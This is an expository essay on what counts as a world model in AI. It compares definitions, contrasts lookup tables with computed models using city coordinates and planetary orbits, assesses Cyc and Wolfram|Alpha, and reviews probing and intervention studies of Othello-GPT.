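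They asked GPT-4 the question ten times, and it answered correctly each time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the two phrases were based on which words usually occur together, which would work for common phrases and fail for rarer ones. A model of how a sphere behaves should not depend on which word people use for it. However, they tested only one pair of questions on a model from 2023, so the result illustrates the distinction better than it measures how much worldly knowledge language models have.

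Machine translation is their example of instrumental knowledge with little or no worldly knowledge. A program might translate well because it has learned how phrases in two languages correspond, without representing what the phrases describe. They think language models also learn more general patterns of this kind. For example, a network learns that a summary should follow the abbreviation "TL;DR".

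Yildirim and Paul leave open whether language models have more than instrumental knowledge. A network has too few weights to memorise all its training text, so training forces it to compress the text. One way to do this is to recover the process that produced the text, which includes the physical situations people were writing about. But text can be compressed in many other ways, and Yildirim and Paul say that believing language models have recovered that process takes "a leap of faith".

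They also treat worldly knowledge as a matter of degree. A rough simulation is enough to tell whether a liquid will flow left or right, while predicting its exact path requires a finer one. They expect a language model to acquire only as much worldly knowledge as its training tasks reward, because detailed models take a lot of computation to run.

A later version of their definition, quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, requires representations to be "behaviorally efficacious" and states that the real processes "typically" involve causal relations. This version is less strict about causes, but it adds that a model has to help produce behaviour, so a perfect model that a system never consulted would no longer count.

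Their definition doesn't require learning. They recommend joining language models to explicit world models, citing Wolfram's essay on the ChatGPT plugin among other works. They don't explain which parts of Wolfram's system would meet their definition, so the citation shows only how they classify the system.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

The definitions so far separate models from non-models. The MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas thinks it is more useful to ask which questions a user can answer with a model and how much work that takes. In his lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024), he compares several models of the solar system.

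A map of the solar system shows the planets' sizes or their distances from the Sun. From the distances, a user can work out how much farther out Saturn is than Mercury, although nobody wrote that number on the map. Eight distances are enough to work out all 28 differences between planets, just as Wolfram|Alpha works out distances between cities from their coordinates. But the map can't show where the planets will be in three weeks.

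An orrery is a mechanical model in which turning a crank moves the planets round the Sun at the right relative speeds. Mercury goes round in about 88 days and the Earth in about 365, so if both are in line with the Sun today, on the same side of it, they will line up that way again in about 116 days. The user can find this by turning the crank. But the builder fixed the orbits in brass, so to find out what would happen if the Earth and Mars swapped places, someone would have to take the orrery apart, recompute the orbits and rebuild it.

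A simulator calculates the gravitational forces between the bodies and moves each body forward in small steps, so it can answer questions about situations that have never occurred. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives the example of a Sun with 5 per cent more mass. If the Sun gained this mass suddenly and the Earth's orbit had been circular, Newton's laws imply that the Earth would move into a smaller, slightly elongated orbit and that a year would last about 332 days. The simulator needs more computing power than the simpler models, and its user has to specify the starting conditions in much more detail.

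Andreas puts a lookup table at the bottom of the scale, according to *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Such a table pairs a fixed set of questions with stored answers and can't answer any others. Mitchell, who wrote the article, doubts that this deserves to be called a model. She also points out that a map or an orrery needs a user who can read it. If brains or neural networks contain models, some other part of them has to read those models, and nobody understands well how this works.

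Andreas applies the same idea to text. A story describes a state of the world, made up of people, objects and the relations between them, and each new sentence updates that state. If Janet gives Jack a top, then Jack has it and Janet no longer does, although the sentence mentions only the giving. This is the STRIPS rule of deleting one fact and adding another. The state also has to leave unspecified whatever the text doesn't specify, such as the colour of the top.

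In August 2024, Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate ordinary text, and higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. He also said that even a map should be free of contradictions, and that language models often aren't. For example, when researchers alter a network so that it treats Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple, its representation of Google doesn't change to match. He compares this to cutting a piece out of a map, pasting it somewhere else and expecting the rest to fit.

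### A test for neural networks

None of these accounts specifies exactly what a researcher should look for inside a network. Li and colleagues tried to give a definition that researchers could test experimentally. It requires only that a network represent the current state of some part of the world. They left the ability to simulate the effects of actions to future work.

An observation function α turns the world, W, into the network's input, X. The network computes an output, Y, from X. An internal state, Z, such as the activations of one layer, divides this computation into two parts. The function f₁ takes X to Z, and f₂ takes Z to Y.

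The model itself, M, is a simplified version of the world. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, W is a real living room, X is the image from a camera, Y is the set of commands to the motors, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. The full diagram looks like this:

```
X ---f₁---> Z ---f₂---> Y
^           |           |
α           g           h
|           v           v
W ---φ₁---> M ---φ₂---> A
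```

The left-hand square gives the basic definition. The function φ₁ goes straight from the world to the model, as when a person marks the robot's position on the plan. The function g reads the position from the network's internal state. Z contains a world model if both routes from W to M give the same result:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The small circle means "after", so the right-hand side means observing the room, running the first part of the network and then reading the result. Mathematicians say the square *commutes*. Real networks are rarely exact, so the equation only has to hold to a good approximation.

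Without further limits, any network would meet this definition. One could choose any function as g, define φ₁ as the result of the longer route, and call that a model. A very complicated g could also work out the robot's position by itself, which would reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues therefore require both g and φ₁ to be simple, and researchers have to choose the permitted kinds of function in advance. For g, researchers often allow only linear functions, which multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results. For φ₁, Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand, because the world is usually too complex to describe mathematically. They admit that this is vague and that in practice it often means asking people to label examples.

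They then add four conditions, each of which has a precise meaning:

- A model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could read it directly from the input X. Otherwise, the first part of the network need not have done anything interesting.
- It is *emergent* if no comparably simple function could read it from the output Y. Otherwise, the task itself would have forced the network to represent it.
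- It is *causal* if the network's output depends on it. This is what the right-hand square of the diagram expresses. A is some aspect of the output, such as the direction in which the robot moves, and h reads it from Y. The model is causal if h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, so that M determines A. A must also vary, since any model could "determine" something that never changed.
- It is *local* if the diagram works only for some part of the world, W′. They cite a language model that tracked the state of a small world described in text, with no evidence that the same representation did anything for other kinds of text. They suspect that local models are the most that anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

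The "learned" condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a network's training data may already contain the hidden state that the network appears to have discovered. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, and a series of angle readings also contains the speed, in the change from one reading to the next. A theorem by Floris Takens generalises this. If a system has n dimensions and someone records a single number at each moment, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings contain a faithful copy of the whole state.

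Text can mislead researchers in the same way. Counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of geography and of social facts such as gender, so finding a map of cities inside a language model with a probe isn't enough to show that the network learned it in this sense. One check is to replace the first part of the network with a random function and test whether an equally simple probe still finds the map. If it doesn't, the trained part probably helped produce the map.

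The definition includes the causal condition because a large network has thousands of activations, and some linear function of them may well match a feature of the world by accident, or match one that the rest of the network ignores. Li and colleagues also define a stronger version, *causally complete*, in which M determines the entire output. They think researchers might find this in networks trained on small mathematical tasks, but not in ChatGPT.

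### The sentiment neuron

Their main worked example comes from a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a network on Amazon reviews to predict the next character of text, and found one neuron whose activation showed whether a review was positive or negative. It did this as well as the best programs of the time. The pieces fit the diagram as follows:

| Symbol | In the experiment |
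|---|---|
| W | The reviewers and their feelings |
| α | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | The text of a review |
| Z | The activations of all the neurons |
| g | Reading the activation of one particular neuron |
| M | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | A person's judgement of that sentiment |
| Y | The next character |
| A | The sentiment of the text that the network writes |

Suppose a customer hates a toaster and writes a review saying so. On one route, a person judges her feelings and labels them negative. On the other, her feelings lead to a text, the network computes its activations from the text, and the value of the one neuron is low. If the two routes agree for nearly all reviews, the left-hand square commutes. The function g is very simple, since it only picks out one number.

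The neuron also meets the next two conditions, "learned" and "emergent". Since g picks out a single number, the comparable function of the input would pick out a single character, and no single character of a review reveals what the writer felt. "Learned" is therefore an easy test here. A linear function of all the words in the review would be a much stronger competitor, because words such as "terrible" and "love" reveal a good deal about sentiment. The model is emergent because the network was trained to predict the next character, which reveals almost nothing about sentiment. If Radford and colleagues had trained the network to classify reviews as positive or negative, finding sentiment inside it would not have been surprising.

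To test whether the neuron mattered, they held its value at zero while the network wrote new text, and people judged the result to be negative. When they held it at one, the text was positive. The sentiment of the output therefore depended on M, as the right-hand square requires. The model isn't causally complete, because knowing that a reviewer is angry doesn't determine which letter comes next. A later paper questioned how much the neuron contributes to predictions, but Li and colleagues consider its results unclear.

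This is a very small world model. It has one entity, the writer, and one property, with no account of why she is angry or what would change her mind. It would not meet Craik's definition or Yildirim and Paul's. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a weak definition because they regard causal models as a very strong sense of the term and want to include weaker ones that are still interesting.

### Why they look inside

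Li and colleagues don't judge whether a network has a world model by how well it performs, although some researchers do. They give two reasons, one of which is an intuition about tic-tac-toe. The game has nine squares, so there are at most 362,880 orders in which two players can fill the board. A programmer could write a program that stores every possible sequence of moves with the resulting position. The program would never make a mistake, but Li and colleagues think it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game.

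Their other reason is that people who argue about world models mostly want to know *how* a system works and whether it will also succeed in situations unlike those in the test. A high score on familiar questions can't settle either one.

The second reason doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because the table covers every possible game and so can't fail on an unfamiliar one. That leaves only the intuition, and their conditions don't capture it either. If the input lists which player chose which square on each turn, a simple sum gives all the squares a player occupies. The board is then already in the input, so a program can't have "learned" it in their sense, whether it looks the position up or works it out from the moves. Telling those two programs apart requires examining the steps between input and output, which a probe that finds the board doesn't do. Nobody could build the complete table for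 a larger game such as chess, and a program that relied on a partial one would fail on games the table left out.

### What each sense requires

The table compares the definitions. "Causal use" means that the system's behaviour has to depend on the model.

| Sense | Entities | Structure | Dynamics | Causal use | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craik | Not specified | Parallels external events | Required | Required, to choose actions | Not required |
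| STRIPS and SHRDLU | Named individually | Logical facts and relations | In separate operators or procedures | Used for plans and answers | None |
| Transition model | Not required | Enough to predict the next state | Required | Used for planning | Required by some definitions |
| Yildirim and Paul | Required | Preserves real causal structure | Required | Required for worldly knowledge | Not required |
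| Andreas | Depends on the questions | Enough to answer the questions | Not for maps, but for orreries and simulators | Depends on the user | Not required |
| Li and colleagues | Not required | M matches the world through simple functions | Not required | Only for a "causal" model | Neural networks only, with a "learned" condition |

A hand-built system could meet most of these definitions if its builders put in the right structure and the system uses it. STRIPS, SHRDLU and orreries were all built by hand. Craik included calculating machines, and Yildirim and Paul use physics engines as examples. Marcus's definition is close to the classical one but doesn't require operators that predict what an action will change.

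Some definitions require a world model to be learned, which excludes hand-built systems no matter how good their contents are. For example, one version of the reinforcement-learning definition requires a world model to be a machine-learning system. Under that definition, handwritten equations for the motion of the planets don't count, even if a trained network that gave identical predictions would.

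The definition by Li and colleagues excludes hand-built programs in a less obvious way. They wrote it for neural networks, but they define "learned" by comparing the input with the internal state, without mentioning training. Someone could draw the same diagram for a hand-written program and check whether the squares commute. This would usually be pointless because the builders already know where they put the model, whereas researchers studying a trained network have to find that out.

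## Stored facts, computed answers and models

One objection to calling a knowledge base a model is that looking things up is not modelling. The tic-tac-toe lookup table that Li and colleagues describe is an example of lookup without modelling. If Wolfram|Alpha and Cyc work the same way, they may hold stable records of cities and horses without having a world model.

### Lookup and computation

The philosopher Ned Block described a much larger table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in, say, an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with that remark and replies with the next line. After each later remark, it searches for one that begins with the whole exchange so far. The replies would be as sensible as an intelligent person's, but Block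 thought the machine had about as much intelligence as a toaster. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, ten turns would allow 10³⁰ conversations. Block's argument needs the machine to be possible only in principle, but real programs have limited storage. A program of ordinary size that correctly answers trillions of different questions can't have stored each answer separately.

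Wolfram|Alpha differs from Block's machine because it computes many of its answers. But computing answers isn't enough to show that a system has a model of the world, since a pocket calculator can multiply any two numbers without representing anything in the world. Programs also mix lookup and computation. For example, a program that computes distances might look up the sines it needs in a table. A better way to tell a model from a list of answers is to change one stored fact and see what else changes.

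### A hundred cities

Suppose a program has to give the distance between any two of 100 cities. It could store every distance in a table. Each city pairs with 99 others and each pair counts once, so the table needs 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 entries. Or it could store a latitude and a longitude for each city, 200 numbers in all, and use one formula to compute any distance. With five cities, both methods store ten numbers, but the table grows much faster as cities are added.

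Take San Francisco, at 37.77° north and 122.42° west, and New York, at 40.71° north and 74.01° west. Their longitudes differ by 48.41°. By the formula already used for Chicago and Tokyo, the angle c between them satisfies:

cos c = sin 37.77° × sin 40.71° + cos 37.77° × cos 40.71° × cos 48.41°

= 0.6125 × 0.6522 + 0.7905 × 0.7580 × 0.6638

= 0.7972

The angle is therefore about 37.13°, or 0.6481 radians, and the distance is 2,566 miles. The same formula gives 1,855 miles from San Francisco to Chicago and 711 miles from Chicago to New York. These two distances add up to 2,566 miles because Chicago lies within about ten miles of the shortest route between San Francisco and New York.

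Now suppose someone changes the distance from San Francisco to Chicago in the table to 1,755 miles. The trip from San Francisco to New York through Chicago then comes to 2,466 miles. That is 100 miles less than the shortest possible trip, so no three places could have those distances.

Editing coordinates can't cause this problem. If a curator corrects the position of Chicago, its 99 distances change, the other 4,851 stay the same, and all of them still fit on one globe. But if the curator enters Chicago's longitude as 87.63° east instead of west, the program puts the city in western China and computes 99 distances that are consistent with one another but wrong.

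The table allows impossible distances because each of its 4,950 entries can be changed separately. The real distances depend on the 200 coordinates of the 100 places. Turning the whole globe changes the coordinates but none of the distances, and it takes three numbers to describe a turn, so the distances depend on only 197 independent quantities. Distances calculated with the formula automatically satisfy the resulting constraints, but anyone who edits the table has to make sure that the entries still do.

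A complete table of correct distances contains enough information to work out how the cities lie relative to one another, though the result might be a mirror image. The lookup program doesn't work out this layout. It only reads one entry, so a curator who moves Chicago has to find and correct all 99 of its entries by hand.

The coordinates also help answer questions that aren't about distance. For example, they show that San Francisco is west of New York, because its longitude is 122.42° west and New York's is 74.01° west. The table of distances can't show this, because a mirror-image globe would have the same distances.

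### Dates and changed masses

Cities stay where they are, so one pair of coordinates will do for any date. For a planet, the program needs a rule that gives its position at a particular time. If the orbit is roughly a circle, the planet's angle after t days is

θ(t) = θ₀ + 360° × t / P

where θ₀ is its angle at the start and P is the number of days it takes to go round the Sun. The Earth takes about 365.25 days and Mars about 687. Suppose they start in line, on the same side of the Sun. After 100 days the Earth has moved 98.6° and Mars 52.4°, so they are 46.2° apart. Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. By the law of cosines, the distance between the planets has grown from 0.52 to about 1.10 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

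With three stored numbers per planet, this rule works for any date. Wolfram|Alpha's planetary algorithm is presumably far more accurate, but it can answer the same sort of question.

Like an orrery, the rule does not include mass, so doubling the Sun's mass in the knowledge base would leave the stored period of 365.25 days unchanged.

To answer the question, the program needs a transition model, such as a simulator that computes the pull of gravity from the masses. A planet at distance r from the Sun accelerates towards it at GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. Doubling M doubles the acceleration, and the simulator computes the new orbit without anyone changing another number.

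The result can also be worked out by hand. If the Earth's orbit was circular, with radius r, its speed v satisfied v² = GM/r. After the Sun's mass doubles, the average of the Earth's nearest and farthest distances from the Sun, a, satisfies

1/a = 2/r − v²/(2GM) = 3/(2r)

so a is two-thirds of r. The Earth would now come within a third of its old distance from the Sun on every orbit. Its year would shrink by a factor of √((2/3)³ ÷ 2), or about 0.385, to roughly 141 days. If the Earth's own mass doubled instead, its year would hardly change, because a planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its own acceleration.

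A model can predict ordinary orbits accurately and still give a wrong answer here. Humble Knowledge's *World models and AI* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network on ten million simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but the physics behind its predictions looked nothing like Newton's and varied from one solar system to another. A programmer can check that a hand-built simulator contains the law of gravity.

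Wolfram's language can solve equations of motion, so a user could enter the equations with a doubled mass and get the new orbit, but then the user has supplied the transition model. The program has its own transition model only if its builders included a procedure that takes the mass as an input and the program can match the English question to that procedure.

Cyc had a different difficulty with suppositions. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), the philosopher B. J. Copeland discusses how Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha represented a substance such as gold as a set of objects. Suppose someone asks what a certain buckle would be like if it were gold. The buckle isn't gold, so it isn't in the set. Copeland thinks adding an imaginary gold buckle to the set would be a desperate measure, because gold might melt at a slightly different temperature in an imagined situation,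 and Cyc could no longer state that every piece of gold has the same melting point. Cyc's contexts could in principle keep the supposition separate from actual facts, but Cyc would still need rules about which facts carry over to the supposition.

### Pratt's questions to Cyc

In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited the Cyc project with a long list of questions. According to Stanford Magazine, he is one of the few independent experts to have questioned the system. Shawn Stoffer quotes three typical examples in the student paper *CYC: Building HAL* (2000). In the first, Tom is 3 inches taller than Dick, who is 2 inches taller than Harry, and Cyc has to work out how much taller Tom is than Harry. The other two ask whether Tom could be taller than himself and whether he could be shorter than Dick.

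All three are easy for a system that places people's heights on one scale. If Harry's height is h inches, Dick's is h + 2 and Tom's is h + 5. Tom is therefore 5 inches taller than Harry, no taller than himself and not shorter than Dick, whatever h is. The scale serves the same purpose as the cities' coordinates, in one dimension instead of two.

A system could also answer the last two questions from rules: nobody is taller than himself, and if one person is taller than another, the first isn't shorter than the second. The first question also requires addition, so the system would have to connect its rules about "taller" with its arithmetic.

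Pratt's list apparently included geography too. Someone later tried the questions on ChatGPT, and users discuss its replies in a forum thread, *AI humor of the day*. One reply was that San Francisco is not west of New York.

Scoring Cyc would be misleading because Pratt's session was short and he hardly got to his list. Stoffer, who had read Pratt's report, writes that Cyc was very impressive as an experiment but seemed unstable and could do little outside a narrow range. Pratt wrote at the end of the report that he had set his expectations too high. He told Stanford Magazine that neither Cyc's reasoning nor its knowledge lived up to its billing. A 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, estimates that Cyc covered less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic reports had led Pratt to expect.

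These accounts suggest that Cyc's main weakness was limited coverage, and it has grown since. Whitten (1996), in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, gives its size in the mid-1990s as about 400,000 assertions, while *Obituary for Cyc* gives a later figure of about 30 million, or 75 times as many. The number of assertions is an unreliable measure of coverage, though. According to the 2001 post, Cyc's staff had cut the number to a quarter shortly before Pratt's visit just by removing redundant assertions.

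Outsiders have had little chance to repeat the test. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, presumes that nearly everything in Cyc is true, because people wrote it by hand. It is harder to find out how much is missing, since nobody has a list of everything that counts as common sense. Any serious test would also need Cycorp's help. Davis asked the company to publish a substantial collection of examples that Cyc can handle, and found the number published up to then "astonishingly small". Most of the published examples combined facts about categories with simple restrictions on what can do what.

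### Correct parts that don't fit together

Even if every assertion in Cyc were true, Cyc could still draw false conclusions from them, because two assertions may use the same symbol in slightly different senses. Davis suspects that this happens and says it would take very careful analysis to detect. Suppose, for example, that a system used one symbol for both Greater London, which has about 9 million people, and the City of London, the old financial district, which covers about 1.1 square miles. It would compute London's density as about 8 million people per square mile.

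Rules can also clash where their subjects meet. The journalist Clive Thompson reported in 2001 that Cyc had once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. Cyc had a correct rule that bronze remains bronze, solid or liquid, but nobody had thought to write a rule that a statue has to keep roughly its original form. Davis points out that a system with enough rules must also keep the wrong ones from interfering, which he expects to be harder.

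A sentence from Lenat (1995) shows how much a system may have to connect. In it, Mary fills a kettle with water and, once it whistles, pours the water into her cup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to know that the water was cold at first and hot later. Even a system with correct rules that kettles whistle when water boils and that tea requires hot water must also recognise that both parts of the sentence are about the same water, and update the water's temperature in between. Lenat offered the sentence as an example of what Cyc was *meant* to handle.

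The same problem could arise in a system built from equations. A program might have a simulator for orbits and a separate table of facts about the Earth, including its average temperature of about 15 °C, both of them correct. If a user doubles the mass of the Sun, the simulator will bring the Earth to a third of its current distance from the Sun at the closest point of each orbit, but the table will still give 15 °C. The program has a model of orbits and a record of the climate, and nothing links them. Users who ask only about the world as it is may never notice the problem.

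The coordinates of 100 cities avoid such problems because one formula relates them all, but no single formula does this for families, statues and tea. Stoffer's paper describes Cyc's assertions as a "sea" in which each is independent of the rest, so that some can contradict others. Contexts separate many of the contradictory assertions, but they don't add connections that nobody has entered.

In *Question templates in the CycIC training set* (2020), Davis analysed questions generated from Cyc to test the common sense of other AI systems. He says the questions mostly show that Cyc has a huge taxonomy of things with properties and "a random collection of inference techniques". One template has 247 questions about which object would probably be damaged by hitting concrete. A system could answer them by checking whether an object belongs to a fragile category, without representing the fall at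 all. Test questions needn't show everything a system can do, so this is only weak evidence about the rest of Cyc.

### Adapting the formal criterion

Li and colleagues wrote their criterion for neural networks and didn't apply it to knowledge bases. The following adaptation goes beyond their paper.

In their diagram, a network infers the state of the world from its input. When someone asks Wolfram|Alpha for the distance from San Francisco to New York, the program uses coordinates that curators entered earlier rather than inferring them from the question.

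The adapted version therefore needs a curation function κ, which takes the world W to the contents of the knowledge base, K. As before, φ₁ goes straight from the world to the model M, in this case the positions of the cities, but g now reads M from the knowledge base. The contents match the world if

φ₁ = g ∘ κ

This tests the curators as well as the program. If a city changes its name, the equation fails until someone updates the record.

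The program must also use what it stores. Let F(K, q) be its answer to question q, and let φ₂(M, q) be the answer that follows from the model. The causal condition is then

F(K, q) = φ₂(g(K), q)

for every question in the relevant range, even after someone edits K. Researchers can check this by changing an entry and seeing whether the answers change as the model requires.

The restriction to simple functions separates storing coordinates from storing a table of distances. With coordinates, g only has to pick out two numbers for each city. With the table, g would have to solve a large set of equations to find the positions, and the distances would fit the mirror image of the globe just as well as the real one. After the bad edit to the distance from San Francisco to Chicago, no set of positions would fit the table. Whether the table counts as a model depends on what the system is supposed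 to model. It fails as a model of where the cities are, but it would count as one if M were merely the list of 4,950 distances.

The "learned" condition doesn't work well for a knowledge base. A question about how far away San Francisco is doesn't give the city's coordinates, so the coordinates would count as "learned" even though a person typed them in. It makes more sense to drop the condition here and treat human authorship as a separate objection.

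### How much of a model each system has

With this in place, "rudimentary" can have a definite meaning. A system has a rudimentary model of some part of the world if:

- it has lasting, updatable records of particular things in that part of the world;
- it derives answers to many different questions from the same records, using procedures that match how those things are related;
- correcting one record changes all the answers that depend on it, and leaves them consistent with one another.

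Such a model is close to what Andreas calls a map, the kind of model Li and colleagues say their definition captures. It doesn't have to predict the effects of actions, represent causes or be learned.

A plain database may or may not qualify as a model. Suppose four people live in a house and the council renames the street. If the database stores the address separately for each person, it needs four edits, and if one is missed, that person will appear to live on a different street from the others. If the database has one record for the house and links each person to it, one edit is enough. The second database has a rudimentary model of who lives where. A printed telephone directory doesn't, since it can't be updated without reprinting and it derives nothing from its entries.

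The table applies each sense of "world model" to a plain database, Wolfram|Alpha and Cyc. The judgements concern what each system contains about the subjects it covers, and those for Cyc rely heavily on its builders' descriptions.

| Sense | Plain database | Wolfram\|Alpha | Cyc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rudimentary | Only if its records are linked | Yes, subject by subject | Yes, where its rules connect |
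| Craik | No | No: it computes some future events, but not to choose its own actions | Unclear: it can reason about events, but there is little public evidence that it tries out actions |
| STRIPS and SHRDLU | Facts only | Facts and formulas, but few everyday actions | Closest match: facts about individuals and general rules |
| Transition model | No | For some physical systems | At most for some events, through separate rules |
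| Yildirim and Paul | No | Where it uses causal equations | Where its rules capture real causes |
| Andreas | A lookup table or a simple map | Maps, orreries and perhaps some simulators | Mostly a map, with rules for some changes |
| Li and colleagues, adapted | Yes, for a suitable M | Yes, for many subjects | Probably, but outsiders can't easily check |
| Definitions that require learning | No | No | No |

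Wolfram|Alpha has persistent, stable, updatable representations across a wide range of subjects, so the argument's second premise is true of it. The program also computes with its records, so the objection that it only looks up answers is unconvincing for questions about distances and planets. The objection is stronger for a question such as France's GDP in 1975, which the program answers by retrieving one number.

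Wolfram|Alpha has many models of separate subjects, some of which share entities and units, but the premise doesn't support the stronger claim that it has a model of *the world*. Its failure on the problem of Mary's marbles shows how little it may contain about an ordinary event. Cycorp claims in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) to have tens of millions of rules that "model the real world and human common sense". Cyc's example about the smiling parent shows that several rules can work together, so the premise is probably true of Cyc too. Neither Pratt's short session nor the published examples can show how often Cyc's rules work together on questions that its builders didn't choose.

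## Whether standalone language models lack a world model

The argument's third premise is that a standalone language model has no persistent, stable, updatable representations of the entities in any slice of the world. Researchers can't check a network's weights by reading them, as they can a knowledge base, so they train probes on its activations, change those activations, and test the network in situations unlike its training data. One of the networks they have examined most closely predicts moves in Othello, the game that Marcus accepts as an exception, and doesn't process English.

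### Reading a board from activations

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Someone who has only a list of the moves therefore has to replay the game to find out who holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, on such lists. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. Nobody gave it the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs. Its main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, and its only task was to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

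The network hadn't simply memorised whole games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of them. When tested on games that did begin with that move, the copy's top choice of next move was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time. It could still have memorised positions, because different lists of moves can lead to the same position.

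Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with a small hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, did much better. The table gives the lowest error for each kind of probe in any layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

| Network | Illegal first choices | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
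|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

This didn't convince everyone. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, explains that a nonlinear probe can be powerful enough to work out the board position itself. If the activations held only a compressed list of moves, the probe might learn to replay the game from them. The comparison with the untrained network partly addresses this objection, because that network's activations also carry information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time when applied to them. But training might have put the moves into a form that is easier to replay.

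In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed the difficulty by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent, at which the probes get about one square wrong in every four boards.

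The labels matter because a linear probe can only add up multiples of its inputs. Suppose the network represents a square with a positive number for "mine" and a negative number for "yours". A positive number then means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. To get the colour, a probe has to multiply this number by another that records whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this, so it fails to find the colours even though the information is there. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the linear result and could not, which changed her view of the evidence.

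Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test that matches representations to the board without labelled examples, and that the models learned very similar features. The researchers had trained these models on Othello games, so the result shows what networks of this kind can learn from lists of moves. It does not show that a chatbot represents the board internally when a user asks it to play.

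### Changing the board

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

Suppose square E6 holds a white disc and the researchers want the network to treat it as black. They run the network on the moves so far and stop partway through the layers. They then adjust the activations for the last move in small steps until the probe classifies E6 as black. They run the next layer on the adjusted activations, adjust its output in the same way, and continue through the final layer. They have to repeat the edit because later layers also use unedited information about earlier moves. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour.

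If the altered board allows eight legal moves, for example, the researchers take the network's eight most probable moves and count the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Across 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Across another 1,000 that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained these unreachable positions, so the network can't have memorised the right moves for them.

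Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. They multiplied their linear probe's direction for "mine" by a constant and added it to the activations at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the represented board, with 0.02 errors.

Othello-GPT therefore represents the board, and its predictions depend on that representation. This is much stronger evidence of a world model than a correct answer to a question about Othello would be. But while a chess program stores a board and updates it after each move, Othello-GPT works out the position from the list of moves each time, and only the list lasts from one move to the next. Whether its representation counts as "persistent" depends on how strictly one reads Marcus's definition.

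### One algorithm or many rules of thumb

A program that follows the rules of Othello can use the same short procedure everywhere on the board. Student researchers in Nanda's training programme looked for such a procedure in Othello-GPT. Their 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concludes that the network probably combines many separate rules, each applying to a small part of the board.

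One rule they found involves four squares in a line, A4 to D4. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because the move may have captured those discs, and later layers usually correct it when it is wrong. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

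There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. In just three layers, the students found neurons that picked out 75 per cent of these arrangements almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 per cent on average, which suggests that the network spreads the computation over many neurons.

Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions with circles on top of circles. She doubts that the network's rules are abstract, since they couldn't easily be adapted to a ten-by-ten board. That test is hard to run, though, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares.

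Readers of the students' report raised a different objection. Replaying a game in order can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to do many things at once. Even a good solution might therefore look like many separate local checks. One reader pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. The important question is whether one short description generates all the checks. The students couldn't rule that out, and counting neurons isn't enough to settle it.

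Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that the network doesn't always compute the board first. From about the thirtieth move, it often computed the legal moves in earlier layers than the full board. This happened more often as the board filled up, when simpler rules may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions correctly late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

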